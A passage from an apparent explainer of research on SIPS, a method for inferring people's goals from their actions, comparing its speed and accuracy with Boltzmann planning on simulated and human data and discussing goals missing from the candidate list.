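| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6.0 s |

The taxi task has only 125 states, so planning for all of them in advance is faster and more accurate than SIPS. The other three tasks have between about 100,000 and 10^30 states. On these, the ordinary Boltzmann method took 15 to 180 times as long as SIPS, and on two of them its answers were no better than guessing. Its calculations visited 250,000 states without producing useful values.

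In the oracle column, where the Boltzmann method had help in choosing what to calculate, it ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in every task. SIPS therefore beat the unaided Boltzmann method mainly because it avoids unnecessary planning, not because the Boltzmann formula described the actors badly. SIPS did give the true goal a higher probability than the oracle in the three larger tasks, for example 90 per cent against 45 with the lettered blocks. Under SIPS's model people follow their plans exactly, so a few steps can be strong evidence for one plan, while the Boltzmann model allows for a slip at every step.

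These actors were all simulated. Some planned optimally. The rest used the limited planner that SIPS assumes, with the same settings, which favours SIPS. The tests used ten particles per goal and no rejuvenation, so they don't show how much rejuvenation helps.

In a smaller test with real people, five participants each produced 30 paths. Three-quarters of the way through a path, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 per cent of the time with the gems and 73 per cent with the blocks. This is encouraging because SIPS had no information about how these people planned. But its accuracy fell to 43 per cent for simulated block-builders that judged their progress only by counting the parts of the goal in place, so it can fail when people plan very differently from its model of planning.

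SIPS gains speed without returning to Boltzmann choice. It uses a Boltzmann formula to decide which states a simulated planner explores, but not to choose actions. At 28 seconds per step, it is still too slow for an assistant that has to react while someone works, and starting up on the intrusion task took more than six minutes.

### Goals that are not on the list

In all these tests, the observer started with a list of at most 20 possible goals. Real situations can have far more. For example, six different lettered blocks can make 1,956 different towers, and at ten particles per goal, SIPS would need almost 20,000 particles to cover them all.

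The observer could instead use the scene to come up with a few goals and plan only for those. Someone who sees "ear" in a half-built tower might first consider "bear", "gear" and "pear". SIPS proposes goals in a similar way, but from a list the researchers supply. Proposals based on progress can be misleading when a person takes a detour, such as going back for a key. If the true goal is never proposed, the observer won't find it, however carefully they plan for the other goals.

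Language models can read a description of a scene and suggest goals that people might have there. They could also write the model of the actor, listing what the person can see, do and believe. This could save time, but GPT-4o overestimated how rationally people choose between gambles, so the modelled actor could be too rational unless someone checks the model against what people do.
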